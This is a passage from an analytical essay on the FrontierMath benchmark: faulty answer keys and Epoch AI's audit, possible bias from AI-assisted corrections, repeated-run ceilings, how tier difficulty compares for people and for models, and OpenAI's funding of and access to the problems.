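On the third problem, the misworded public one, Epoch AI found that several models had given the same answer, 281718171540, which was correct for the question as printed. Models are very unlikely to agree on a twelve-digit number by chance, so when several give the same one and it differs from the answer key, the problem itself may contain an error.

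*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible but wrong answer key in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. The problem asks for the pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, but $(9,2)$ also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, all pairs with $m^2+n^2=5(mn-1)$, and a grading model that followed the key marked it wrong.

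A model can still get credit for a faulty problem, for example if the statement is ambiguous and the model chooses the intended reading. This seems to have happened fairly often in FrontierMath. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in the base set at least once. The audit later found 128 faulty problems in that set, at most ten of them public, so only 162 to 172 of the private problems were sound. If all 165 solved problems had been sound, models would already have solved nearly every sound private problem, at a time when the best single run solved 29%. It is much more likely that some of the 165 contained errors that didn't prevent models from getting credit. The share of problems that were impossible to score on in v1 was therefore probably well below 42%.

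### Why expert review missed the errors

A second review counts only the errors its reviewers notice. If a share $e$ of the problems is faulty and a reviewer notices a given fault with probability $d$, the review will find an error rate of $e \times d$. With $e = 0.42$ and a measured rate of 0.05, $d$ is about 0.12, so reviewers noticed roughly one error in eight. This estimate is rough because the subsample came from an earlier, smaller version of the set.

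Such a low rate is less surprising given that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of solving the problem from scratch saves most of that time, but also starts from the author's assumptions and can easily overlook a case the author missed.

A careful audit of Omni-MATH still missed faulty problems. A PhD-level mathematician went through every problem twice, adding missing information and tagging problems that were unsolvable or unsuitable for automatic grading. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which two grading models disagreed. In 14 cases, they found a fault in the problem that the first audit had missed. Eleven of these problems had wrong or incomplete answers, and three had unclear statements. Ballon and colleagues note that the ambiguities became clear only when someone tried to solve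 the problems. The 14% rate doesn't apply to Omni-MATH as a whole, since one would expect more faulty problems where graders disagree.

Low scores also made errors in FrontierMath harder to see. When the best models failed 98% of the problems, a problem with a wrong answer key looked the same as a very hard one. Once models could solve a good share of the problems, their answers became a quick way to check the keys. Before that, a check of similar quality would have taken a specialist days for each problem.

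### A similar audit in Leipzig

Another benchmark from the same spring went through a similar process, which its organizers documented in more detail. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) presents 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote based on published research. As in FrontierMath, each question has one definite answer meant to be unguessable.

After the workshop where most of the questions were submitted, a language model checked each one for typos in the mathematics, inconsistencies, missing content and errors in reasoning. It flagged 16 possible problems, and the organizers wrote to the authors about them. As a result, 12 question statements were revised, mostly in minor ways, and 3 questions were removed. Authors also corrected 4 answers during later test runs. At most 19 of about 100 questions were therefore faulty, less than half FrontierMath's rate.

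But the Leipzig authors had an advantage. Before submitting a question, they saw how five current models answered it, and many then revised the question or their own answer. They also had to write out a full solution, which exposed more mistakes, and all contributors could read one another's questions. The 19 don't include errors caught in these ways. FrontierMath's first authors wrote in 2024, when models could solve almost none of their problems and so couldn't provide a useful check.

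Errors like these are common in other fields too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which contained faulty problems. These problems accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined. FrontierMath's error rate is high, but probably more because hard problems with exact answers are difficult to write than because Epoch AI was careless.

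### The same models before and after

Epoch AI said that rankings were similar on v2 and that scores were higher across the board. The increases varied greatly, as two models' results on Tier 4 show.

GPT-5 Pro's score on the private problems rose from 15% (7 of 48) in v1, after the January regrading, to 20% (8 of 41) in v2. About half of that rise comes from removing seven problems, since 7 correct answers out of 41 would be 17%.

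GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at the "xhigh" effort setting rose from 35% to 73%, or from about 17 of 48 problems in v1 to 30 of 41 in v2. (The score of about 75% in the previous section's table would be 31.) Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the audit, solved all 12 afterward, and kept all its earlier points, it would have reached only 29. At least one more correct answer must have come from a problem the audit left unchanged.

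The unexplained part is larger under more realistic assumptions. If none of the faulty problems could earn a point in v1, and all 12 corrected ones were private, then GPT-5.5's 17 correct answers came from 29 sound problems, a success rate of 59%. At that rate it would have solved about 24 of the 41 problems in v2, six fewer than it did.

The way the audit found errors could explain some of those six. An AI-assisted review will most easily find mistakes in problems that AI can solve, so the corrected problems may have been easier for GPT-5.5 than the average Tier 4 problem. That could bring the expected score close to 29, and chance could account for the rest. In Epoch AI's repeated runs of GPT-5 on the base set, two runs typically differed on about 32 of the 290 problems. At the same rate, two runs on 41 problems would differ on four or five, some in each direction. A net gain of one or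 two problems would therefore be ordinary, but six would be unusual.

A change in the test is another possibility. Epoch AI's documentation gives the same prompt, token limits and Python libraries for v1 and v2, so the difference would have to come from something else, such as server failures in the earlier run or an update to the model. Neither the changelog nor the newsletter breaks the increase down. Most likely, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the corrected problems and was also somewhat lucky.

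The v1 scores also understated the progress from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5, which was 10 problems ahead in v1 and 22 ahead in v2. Correcting a problem only helps a model that can solve it, so the errors lowered the strongest models' scores most. The ranking stayed the same because every model faced the same faulty problems, but the gaps between models were too small.

The v1 curve is therefore a reasonable guide to which model was ahead at a given time, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the mathematics the models could do. It is least reliable near the end. Only 29 to 31 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems were sound, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already answered 18 correctly (38%) and GPT-5.5 Pro 19 (40%). There were far fewer points left to gain than the percentages suggest, which could explain the apparent plateau. No single factor converts old scores to new ones either, since GPT-5 Pro's score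 grew by about a third and GPT-5.5's doubled.

### Could the audit favor the models' answers?

Epoch AI used AI to help correct a test that it then used to score AI. This could introduce a bias even if every correction is right. A review that focuses on problems where models' answers differ from the key will find errors that lowered models' scores, but tend to miss errors that raised them. Errors that raised scores should be rarer in FrontierMath, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the problem's author to reach the same wrong answer.

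A more serious risk is that several models make the same mistake and reviewers trust them because they agree. One Tier 4 author gave Epoch AI an example. He thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to prove it in his own research, and says that trying to do so might reveal that the truth is more subtle. Models that share the assumption could all reach the same wrong number, and a reviewer who relied on their agreement would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

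Human review protects against this if the reviewers go back to the mathematics. Their job is easier than the original reviewers' was, because they have two solutions with different results and can focus on which one is right at the step where they diverge. In three of the four late corrections in Leipzig, the authors changed their answer to the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth, the author agreed that the original answer was wrong but settled on one that differed from the model's. Four cases are very few, but at least that author didn't simply accept the model's answer.

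Ambiguous statements are harder to correct neutrally, because more than one reading can be legitimate. If the reviewer adds a condition that selects the reading most models had adopted, the problem becomes easier for them. In two of the benchmarks in the physics audit, the experts only corrected reference solutions or added assumptions needed for a unique answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* still warns that scores before and after these repairs may not be strictly comparable. Removing problems could also raise scores. If the seven problems Epoch AI dropped from Tier 4 were ones whose answers nobody could settle, the tier may have lost some of its hardest material.

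The scores provide some evidence against a large bias. If the corrections had favored one model's answers, that model should have moved up the rankings, but the rankings stayed similar. Comparing rankings would not reveal a bias that all strong models shared, however. GPT-5 Pro's small gain suggests that the corrected problems remained hard.

GPT-6.1 Sol's later perfect score is evidence that the answer keys are correct. The audit left at least 29 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems unchanged. For those, each problem's author and the model reached the same answer independently, which is strong evidence that the answer is right, unless the model had learned it in training. Agreement on the corrected problems is weaker evidence, because a model may have helped choose the new answers. As of November 17, 2026, Epoch AI's changelog listed no corrections after June 12.

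The audit also provides a test for memorization. A model that had memorized the official v1 answers would have reproduced the wrong ones too, earning points that it would lose when Epoch AI corrected the answer keys. GPT-5.5's score instead rose sharply after the corrections, which is hard to explain if it was relying mainly on memorized answers. But a model that had only become very good at this style of problem would have improved in the same way.

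## Repeated runs and the problems no model had solved

A model's score can rise because it more consistently solves problems that models have already solved, or because it solves problems that no model had solved before. In October 2025, Epoch AI proposed tracking the two separately, treating the former as better reliability and the latter as a meaningful advance in capability.

A model that makes fewer mistakes on problems it could already solve may not have learned any mathematics it could use elsewhere. Solving problems that no model had solved before is better evidence of transfer, although these problems still have the same form as those solved earlier.

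### What repeated runs measure

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ independent runs. If the model has a probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ in a single run, its expected pass@N on $n$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}N=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^N\bigr].$$

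With $N=1$, pass@N is the ordinary score. As $N$ grows, it approaches the share of problems on which the model has any chance of being marked correct. A wrong answer key usually makes that chance practically zero, which lowers the limit for even the most able model.

The measure is useless if guesses can succeed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 32 independent random guesses will include the right answer 99.99% of the time. FrontierMath's launch rule, which keeps the chance of a correct guess below 1%, is strict enough for a single run but not for many. At a full 1%, at least one of 32 independent guesses would be correct 28% of the time, and at least one of 127 would be correct 72% of the time. Epoch AI therefore relies on the typical answer being much harder to guess than the rule requires.

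When a problem requires an exact answer, a close estimate earns no more credit than a blind guess. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines 11 independent runs of an unnamed model on a Tier 4 problem he wrote. He used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to analyze Epoch AI's reports of the runs. In three runs, the model extrapolated from small cases and submitted estimates 6.4% to 6.8% too high. In two others, it submitted zero. Only one run produced the correct integer, using a program.

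### GPT-5's 32 runs

On some benchmarks, pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, so each doubling of the number of runs adds the same number of percentage points. If that continued indefinitely, enough runs would solve every problem. To test whether this pattern holds for FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of the v1 base set, with ten times its usual token budget.

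| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling. Epoch AI extrapolated that another 32 runs would add half a point and further runs almost nothing, which would put the limit below 50%. It acknowledged that the data would also fit a curve that grows very slowly without limit. Because of a bug, the runs used medium reasoning effort instead of high, but this probably made little difference, since the two settings scored 25% and 27% on the standard scaffold.

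GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once across repeated runs, but in a typical run it solved 85 of them, or 63%. If it had solved all 134 in every run, its score would have been 46% instead of 29%.

Epoch AI also drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems needed only a few dozen more tries, but it can't rule out rarer successes. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving such a problem. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance of all 1,000 attempts failing.

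Naskręcki's 11 runs suggest that success may not depend on a series of independent steps. His solution has seven steps, which the model fully worked out, in order, in 5, 7, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 of the runs. If the steps were independent, a complete solution would turn up about once in 93,000 runs. It turned up in one of 11, and only that run completed the third, fifth and seventh steps. The ten failed runs earned an average of 2.2 points out of 7. One success is weak evidence, but recognizing that the objects belonged to a special class seems to have made the rest much easier. Extra runs on a problem like this give the model more chances to reach one rare insight.

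### The pooled runs and the 70% ceiling

To see what other models could add, Epoch AI combined the GPT-5 runs with 95 others:

- 52 runs of various models from its public results
- 20 runs of o4-mini
- 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded
- 1 run of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think
- 6 miscellaneous runs

At least one of the 127 runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, an ever-solved share of 57%.

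The models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other group had solved. Epoch AI concluded that even models from different developers have similar skills. This is consistent with a shared general ability, but also with training on the same published mathematics.

ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, gained more from repeated runs than GPT-5 did. It solved 80 problems in a typical run, five fewer than GPT-5, but 142 over 16 runs, more than GPT-5 solved in 32. Its pass@N rose from 27% to 49%, and the last doubling, from 8 runs to 16, still added four points. Perhaps search makes the runs more varied, because a query can sometimes turn up a result the model would not have recalled.

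Epoch AI then estimated how far the pool of solved problems could grow if it kept rerunning the same models. It added one percentage point for GPT-5 and six for ChatGPT Agent, assuming that they would solve different problems, which brought the total to 64%. It had no good way to extrapolate for the other models, so it assumed they would add another six points, for a total of 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20%.

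Epoch AI had also separately projected that a model would score the same 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026. Scores on v1 fell well short. The highest on the base set was 52.4%, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported for GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on v2 in mid-2026, but by then Epoch AI had corrected the problems.

GPT-5.5 Pro's score corresponds to 152 problems, fewer than the 165 that models had already solved by October 2025. The rise in v1 base-set scores after that date, from 85 problems to 152, could therefore have come entirely from better reliability. Some of the 152 may be problems no model had solved before, but the scores alone can't show whether any are.

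### Did the ceiling come from wrong answers?

The errors found in the 2026 audit may also explain why the curves flattened. According to Epoch AI's changelog, 172 of the 300 base-set problems in v1 needed no correction. That is 57%, the same as the share solved, so the solved problems and the sound problems may have been largely the same ones. The last v1 scores are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 Pro used more computing time than GPT-5.5 but solved only two more base-set problems, as one would expect if few problems remained that a model could get credit for.

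The solved problems were not necessarily the sound ones, however, even though the two percentages are equal. The 165 solved problems and the 162 to 172 sound ones could have had as few as 37 in common or as many as 165. If they had 130 in common, for example, 35 of the solved problems would have been faulty and 32 to 42 sound problems would have remained unsolved. Finding the actual overlap would require comparing the list of solved problems with the list of corrected ones, but the changelog gives only totals.

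Even without those lists, the audit undermines Epoch AI's estimate that 70% of problems were solvable, 10% faulty and 20% too hard. With 43% faulty, the first two shares add up to more than 100%, so some faulty problems must have been solvable or the 70% was too high. The calculation therefore no longer shows that any sound problem was beyond the models.

The ten problems that GPT-5 failed another 100 times are also less informative about its mathematical ability than they seemed, because repeated failure to match a wrong answer doesn't measure that ability. Faulty problems should be more common among unsolved problems than in the set as a whole, so one would expect at least four of the ten to have had errors. If models had solved nearly all the sound problems and few of the faulty ones, almost all ten had errors.

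The v2 scores also don't show how much the models improved on the base set. Claude Fable 5's 87% is about 248 problems, at least 83 more than the entire October pool. But Epoch AI had corrected at least 113 private problems in the meantime, so the corrections could account for all 83. Running the October models many times on v2 would test this directly. The closest available comparison is GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, where the corrections helped it solve only one more problem. If the base set is similar, most of the 83 reflect better models, although a single run can't show what GPT-5 Pro might have solved in 32 runs.

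### New solutions on Tier 4

The history is clearer for Tier 4, because Epoch AI reported newly solved problems along with several of the record scores. When the tier came out in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems across all runs. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, even those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified.

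The table shows how the count grew on the 48 private problems of v1.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Already solved by some model | New | Total ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, two runs | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 17 | 1 | – |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4, ten runs | 18 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Spring 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 | 20 | 3 | 25 |

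The last total follows from Zheng and colleagues' account. Their system solved three new problems and missed two that others had solved, so 22 must have been solved before its run. Some totals rise by more than the new solutions in the table because other models solved problems in between. The count was also sometimes slightly low because the grader fault that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 had kept one solved problem on the unsolved list.

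By January 2026, the leading systems could solve most of the problems that earlier models had solved in a single run. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of 13 such problems and the co-mathematician solved 20 of 22, so better reliability alone could add little to their scores. Between January and the spring, the best score rose by eight problems, from 15 to 23, and the total ever solved also rose by eight. Higher scores on Tier 4 therefore depended on problems that no model had solved before, whereas higher scores on the v1 base set may not have.

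Some of these new solutions came from extra attempts or computing time. GPT-5.4 solved 13 problems in the single run that OpenAI reports. Epoch AI then ran it ten more times, and it solved 18 at least once, the same number that the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. Models had solved only 20 problems altogether, so both versions must have solved at least 16 of the same problems.

One of those ten runs produced the first solution to a problem by Naskręcki, probably the one in his analysis. A model that solves a problem once in 11 attempts can reach the answer, but a mathematician could hardly rely on it. GPT-5.4 Pro's own new solution appears to have used a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours for each problem, so its three new solutions may be due as much to the time allowed as to better mathematics.

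By September 12, 2026, each of the 41 private problems in v2 had been solved by at least one model. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. As 量子位 points out, this is consistent with Astra's score of 97.6%, because another model could have solved the problem Astra missed in that run.

At least 16 of those 41 problems therefore got their first credited solution between the spring and September. Corrections could explain up to 12 of these solutions. The remaining problems, at least four, had correct statements and answers all along, but every earlier system had failed to solve them. They are the best evidence in these counts that the models gained new capability. There were probably more than four, because some of the 25 problems solved on v1 are likely to be among those Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

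Epoch AI had suggested that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, but the last one was solved after 14 months. Its author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Familiarity with the style of problem doesn't easily explain, on its own, how Astra found much the same solution as Pantone, though it could explain why a problem that resists shortcuts was among the last to be solved.

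## Whether the tiers rank difficulty for people and for models

Progress from the base set to Tier 4 is evidence of transfer from easier to harder mathematics only if Tier 4 is actually harder. Epoch AI says it designed the Tier 4 problems "to surpass Tier 3 in difficulty," as quoted by Zheng and colleagues, but a problem's tier label reflects how hard its authors and reviewers expected it to be. The main check of those expectations against people's actual results is a competition with 23 problems.

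### The MIT competition

In 2025, Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to compete at MIT. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems from the base set. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Seven problems were accessible to good undergraduates, and the other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

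The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between three and six. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium effort, solved five (22%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. Between them, the teams solved eight problems (35%), including those five.

The average probably understates what experts can do, because about half of a typical team were undergraduates and no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. The combined score makes up for missing expertise, but it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these problems would be 20–30%.

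The competition also had a larger share of hard problems than the base set, with 70% from Tier 3 rather than 40%. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the base set, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI therefore suggested a human baseline of 30–50% and expected models to exceed it by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November 2025, within that range, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in early 2026, at the top of it.

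Epoch AI had doubts about the adjustment because the same weights gave o4-mini 37%, about twice its 19% score on the full base set. The results for each tier, which can be calculated from the published percentages, help explain why.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

With weights of 20%, 40% and 40% for the three tiers, o4-mini's adjusted score is

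$$0.2\cdot\tfrac14+0.4\cdot\tfrac23+0.4\cdot\tfrac{2}{16}\approx 0.37.$$

No other split of o4-mini's five correct answers rounds to 37%. For the teams, the split in the table gives 52%. The only other split that comes close has no Tier 1 problems, which is impossible because at least one team solved each problem that o4-mini did.

Each Tier 2 problem therefore counts for 13 points of the adjusted score. If o4-mini had missed one more, its adjusted score would have been 23%, close to the 19% it got on the full set. Luck on one problem could explain most of the discrepancy, though Epoch AI suspected that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers. The human baseline of 30–50% depends on the same three Tier 2 problems.

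The tiers were in the expected order of difficulty for the teams. Tier 2 looks easier than Tier 1 for o4-mini, but the samples of three and four problems are too small to establish that. Still, all three problems that a team solved and o4-mini missed were in Tier 1, which is meant to be the easiest.

### What the competition leaves out

The time limit makes it hard to tell how difficult Tier 3 is for people. Even if a team's five members had all worked separately, each problem would have received less than an hour of one person's time. Participants who answered a survey spent 40 minutes on average on their favorite problem, well short of the several hours that Epoch AI expects a specialist to need. Participants produced two Tier 3 solutions in an afternoon, and Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do much better with more time. o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

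The scoring may also have lowered the number of problems solved. Advanced problems earned two points and easier ones earned one point. Teams also got a bonus point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem. A team trying to win might therefore spend an hour on a hard problem instead of finishing two easier ones.

However, the choice of problems favored people. Epoch AI picked problems that needed little background or matched the participants' expertise, to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. The full benchmark covers more fields than any one person knows well.

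Nobody knew at the time how many of the competition problems had errors. If errors were as common among them as in the rest of the base set, about ten of the 23 were faulty. In that case, some of the 15 problems that no team solved may have had wrong answer keys, which would have lowered both the human scores and o4-mini's.

The competition included no Tier 4 problems, so the only evidence of how hard people find that tier is its creators' estimates. Tiers 1 and 2 have a human baseline, but it consists of only seven problems.

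### Solve rates within the base set

Models' results on the first three tiers mostly match the tiers' difficulty ranking. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a blog post about o3, quotes figures from Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer. Of the problems that models had solved by then, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. The tiers made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the set at the end of November 2024, so models had solved about four times as large a share of Tier 1 as of Tier 3.

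Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts. A problem's tier reflects the difficulty of the solution its author had in mind, so a Tier 3 problem can be easy if it has a shortcut the author didn't notice.

In OpenAI's test, o3-mini did almost as well on Tier 3 (28%) as on the whole set (32%). If the test used the 180 problems available in November 2024, about 45 were in Tier 3, and the model would have solved about 13 of those and a third of the rest. The gap between Tier 3 and the other problems would be about five percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of eight points.

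In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini at medium effort solved a much higher share of Tier 1 problems than of Tier 2 and 3 problems. The two tests differed in reasoning time and possibly in the problems, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. It may be that long reasoning helps more on Tier 3 problems, where a model has more to try and more mistakes to catch.

In later results, models again solved more of the lower tiers than the higher ones. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved about half of Tier 1 and smaller shares of the higher tiers. It scored 29% on the base set, so it must have solved about 24% of Tiers 2 and 3 together. Epoch AI saw the same pattern with GPT-5, and when it pooled 127 runs in October 2025, solve rates were also higher on the lower tiers.

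These results may partly reflect errors in v1. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't break down the base-set corrections by tier. If errors were more common in Tier 3, where solutions are harder to check, models would have scored lower there even on problems they could solve.

### From a clear gap to none

Every model in the v1 rows below did worse on Tier 4 than on the base set. Grok 4's two base-set scores come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*.

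| Version | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Grok 4 | 12% and 14% | 2% | 10–12 |
| v1 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | 19 |
| v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 19 |
| v1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| v1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% | 12 |
| v2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | −1 |

Errors in v1 are unlikely to have created the gap, because they affected 43% of the base set and 38% of Tier 4. They probably made it look smaller. If 40% of the problems in both sets could earn no credit, a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 18. Errors could also explain why the gap narrowed for the last v1 models. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% on the base set was close to the 57% of problems without errors, while it had more room to improve on Tier 4.

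Claude Fable 5's nearly equal scores on the base set and Tier 4, which The Decoder reported, are harder to interpret because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. Odds, the number of problems solved divided by the number missed, are less affected by this limit. Gemini 3 Pro's odds on the base set were just over two and a half times its odds on Tier 4. If the same ratio held for Fable 5, its 87% on the base set would correspond to about 72% on Tier 4, or 29 of the 41 problems, but it solved 36. The lack of room therefore seems to explain only part of the narrowing of the gap, although the rest is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance.

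Fable 5's score on Tier 4 alone is also imprecise. It answered 36 of 41 problems correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 75% to 95%. Tier 4 could therefore be up to 12 points harder for this model than the base set, or up to 8 points easier.

The base set is also a poor stand-in for Tier 3, because it includes the easier tiers. Fable 5 missed about 37 of the 285 private problems in the base set. If all of those were in Tier 3, the model solved about two thirds of that tier and did considerably better on Tier 4. If its misses were spread evenly across the base set, Tiers 3 and 4 were about equally hard for the model.

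### Why people and models may disagree about difficulty

The way Epoch AI built Tier 4 could have produced a gap that later models don't show. Scientific American reports that Glazer started the new tier after finding that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the earlier questions. Epoch AI then paid authors for problems that o4-mini failed, which guaranteed that the problems were hard for o4-mini and probably made them hard for models with similar weaknesses. A model trained a year later may lack those weaknesses, in which case this selection wouldn't make the problems especially hard for it.

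The two sets also had different groups of authors. Base-set authors rated their own problems, so one author's 4 for creativity might be another's 3. To put Tier 3 and Tier 4 on one scale, the same reviewers would have to rate a mixture of both without knowing which set each problem came from.

Even consistent ratings could mislead, because the labels combine several kinds of difficulty. Second Thoughts argued that language models already had superhuman background knowledge and were good at long calculations, so creativity was the remaining barrier. On that view, a high-tier problem can be easy for a model if it was rated hard mainly because few people know the relevant theory.

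Epoch AI's analysis of Deep Think gives only partial support to this view. It compared the model's results with the authors' ratings:

| Rating | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 |
| Precision of execution | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

Deep Think did worse on problems that required more background knowledge. In the MIT results, o4-mini likewise solved about four of the eight problems that required undergraduate background or less, but only about one of the other 15. Success had almost no relationship with creativity ratings, which should have mattered most if creativity was the barrier. One possible reason is that knowing the literature can substitute for invention. Authors may also be bad at rating creativity.

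All three correlations are weak. The strongest, for precision, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in which problems the model solved. The ratings give some information about a model's average performance over many problems but very little about whether it will solve a particular one.

Deep Think also failed on a problem from the 2024 IMO that is hard for a different reason. A snail has to cross a large grid with hidden monsters, and each encounter sends it back to the start. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The answer is three, and finding the strategy takes cleverness but almost no background knowledge. Deep Think failed all ten times, although four times it gave the right number with an invalid argument. The same model had solved five Tier 4 problems, which few professional mathematicians could even read without preparation.

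Equal scores on Tier 4 and the base set could mean that Fable 5 has mastered what makes Tier 4 hard for people, which would be evidence of transfer from easy to hard problems. But the scores could also be equal because Tier 4 was never much harder for a model with Fable 5's knowledge, in which case they would not be evidence of transfer.

### What a usable scale would need

School competition problems have a better difficulty scale. Epoch AI made it in 2025 by combining two existing sets of ratings for problems from the AIME, the US national olympiad and the IMO. At the upper end, Evan Chen had rated every problem individually. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems up to level 5, and GPT-5 solved 69% at level 6. Experimental models solved both level 8 problems from the 2025 IMO, but no model in the comparison solved any of the three level 9 problems. AlphaProof, a Google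 system from 2024 that writes formal proofs, had solved one of those three. Success rates fell roughly as the ratings rose, although there were very few problems at the top levels.

Competitions also record how many people solve each problem. Only 1% of contestants got full marks on the hardest 2024 IMO problem that Epoch AI gave Deep Think. Of the problems that AI solved at the 2025 IMO, the hardest for contestants was solved by 16% of them. FrontierMath has no comparable figures except for the 23 competition problems.

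Without human results, difficulty can be estimated from models' answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that solver $j$ gets problem $i$ right is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the solver's ability, $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply success rises with ability. If the tiers form a scale for models, the estimated $b_i$ should mostly increase from one tier to the next. A negative $a_i$, which means that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, would be a reason to check the answer key.

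This requires data on which model solved which problem, and it works best with models that solve some problems and miss others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a similar curve to whole benchmarks, warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models score near zero on them. Most models also scored near zero on Tier 4 in 2025, while the best models now score too high on it to be as useful for this comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max would be more informative because it scored 46.3% on Tier 4 of v2 in its better run. Its solve rates on Tiers 1, 2 and 3 of v2 would show whether a gap remains once the errors are gone.

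A difficulty scale built only from models' answers ranks difficulty only for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) links such a scale to the time people take to complete the same tasks. FrontierMath already has a rough version of these times. According to Second Thoughts, the creativity rating is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating is the number of hours needed to compute the answer afterward. But these are estimates, made mostly by people who already knew the solution.

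Measured times would have to come from mathematicians who know the field but haven't seen the problem. A sample from each tier might be enough, but even a sample would take a long time in Tier 4. If Naskręcki is right that someone with a doctorate needs at least a month to find an approach, one attempt at each of ten problems would take at least ten months of a mathematician's time.

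## OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, owns the problems in the base set, and has the official solutions to most of them. No other AI company has that access. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in December 2024, but it didn't explain who owned the problems and who could see them until late January 2025, after a contractor had complained in public.

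### The commission and the launch

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before choosing OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had already paid for a pilot. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI's fullest account of the deal, states that OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems. Contributors earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a blog post from January 2025. At those rates, 300 problems would cost between $90,000 and $300,000 in fees. *Funders*, Epoch AI's list of its donors and clients, includes OpenAI's commission but not the amount.

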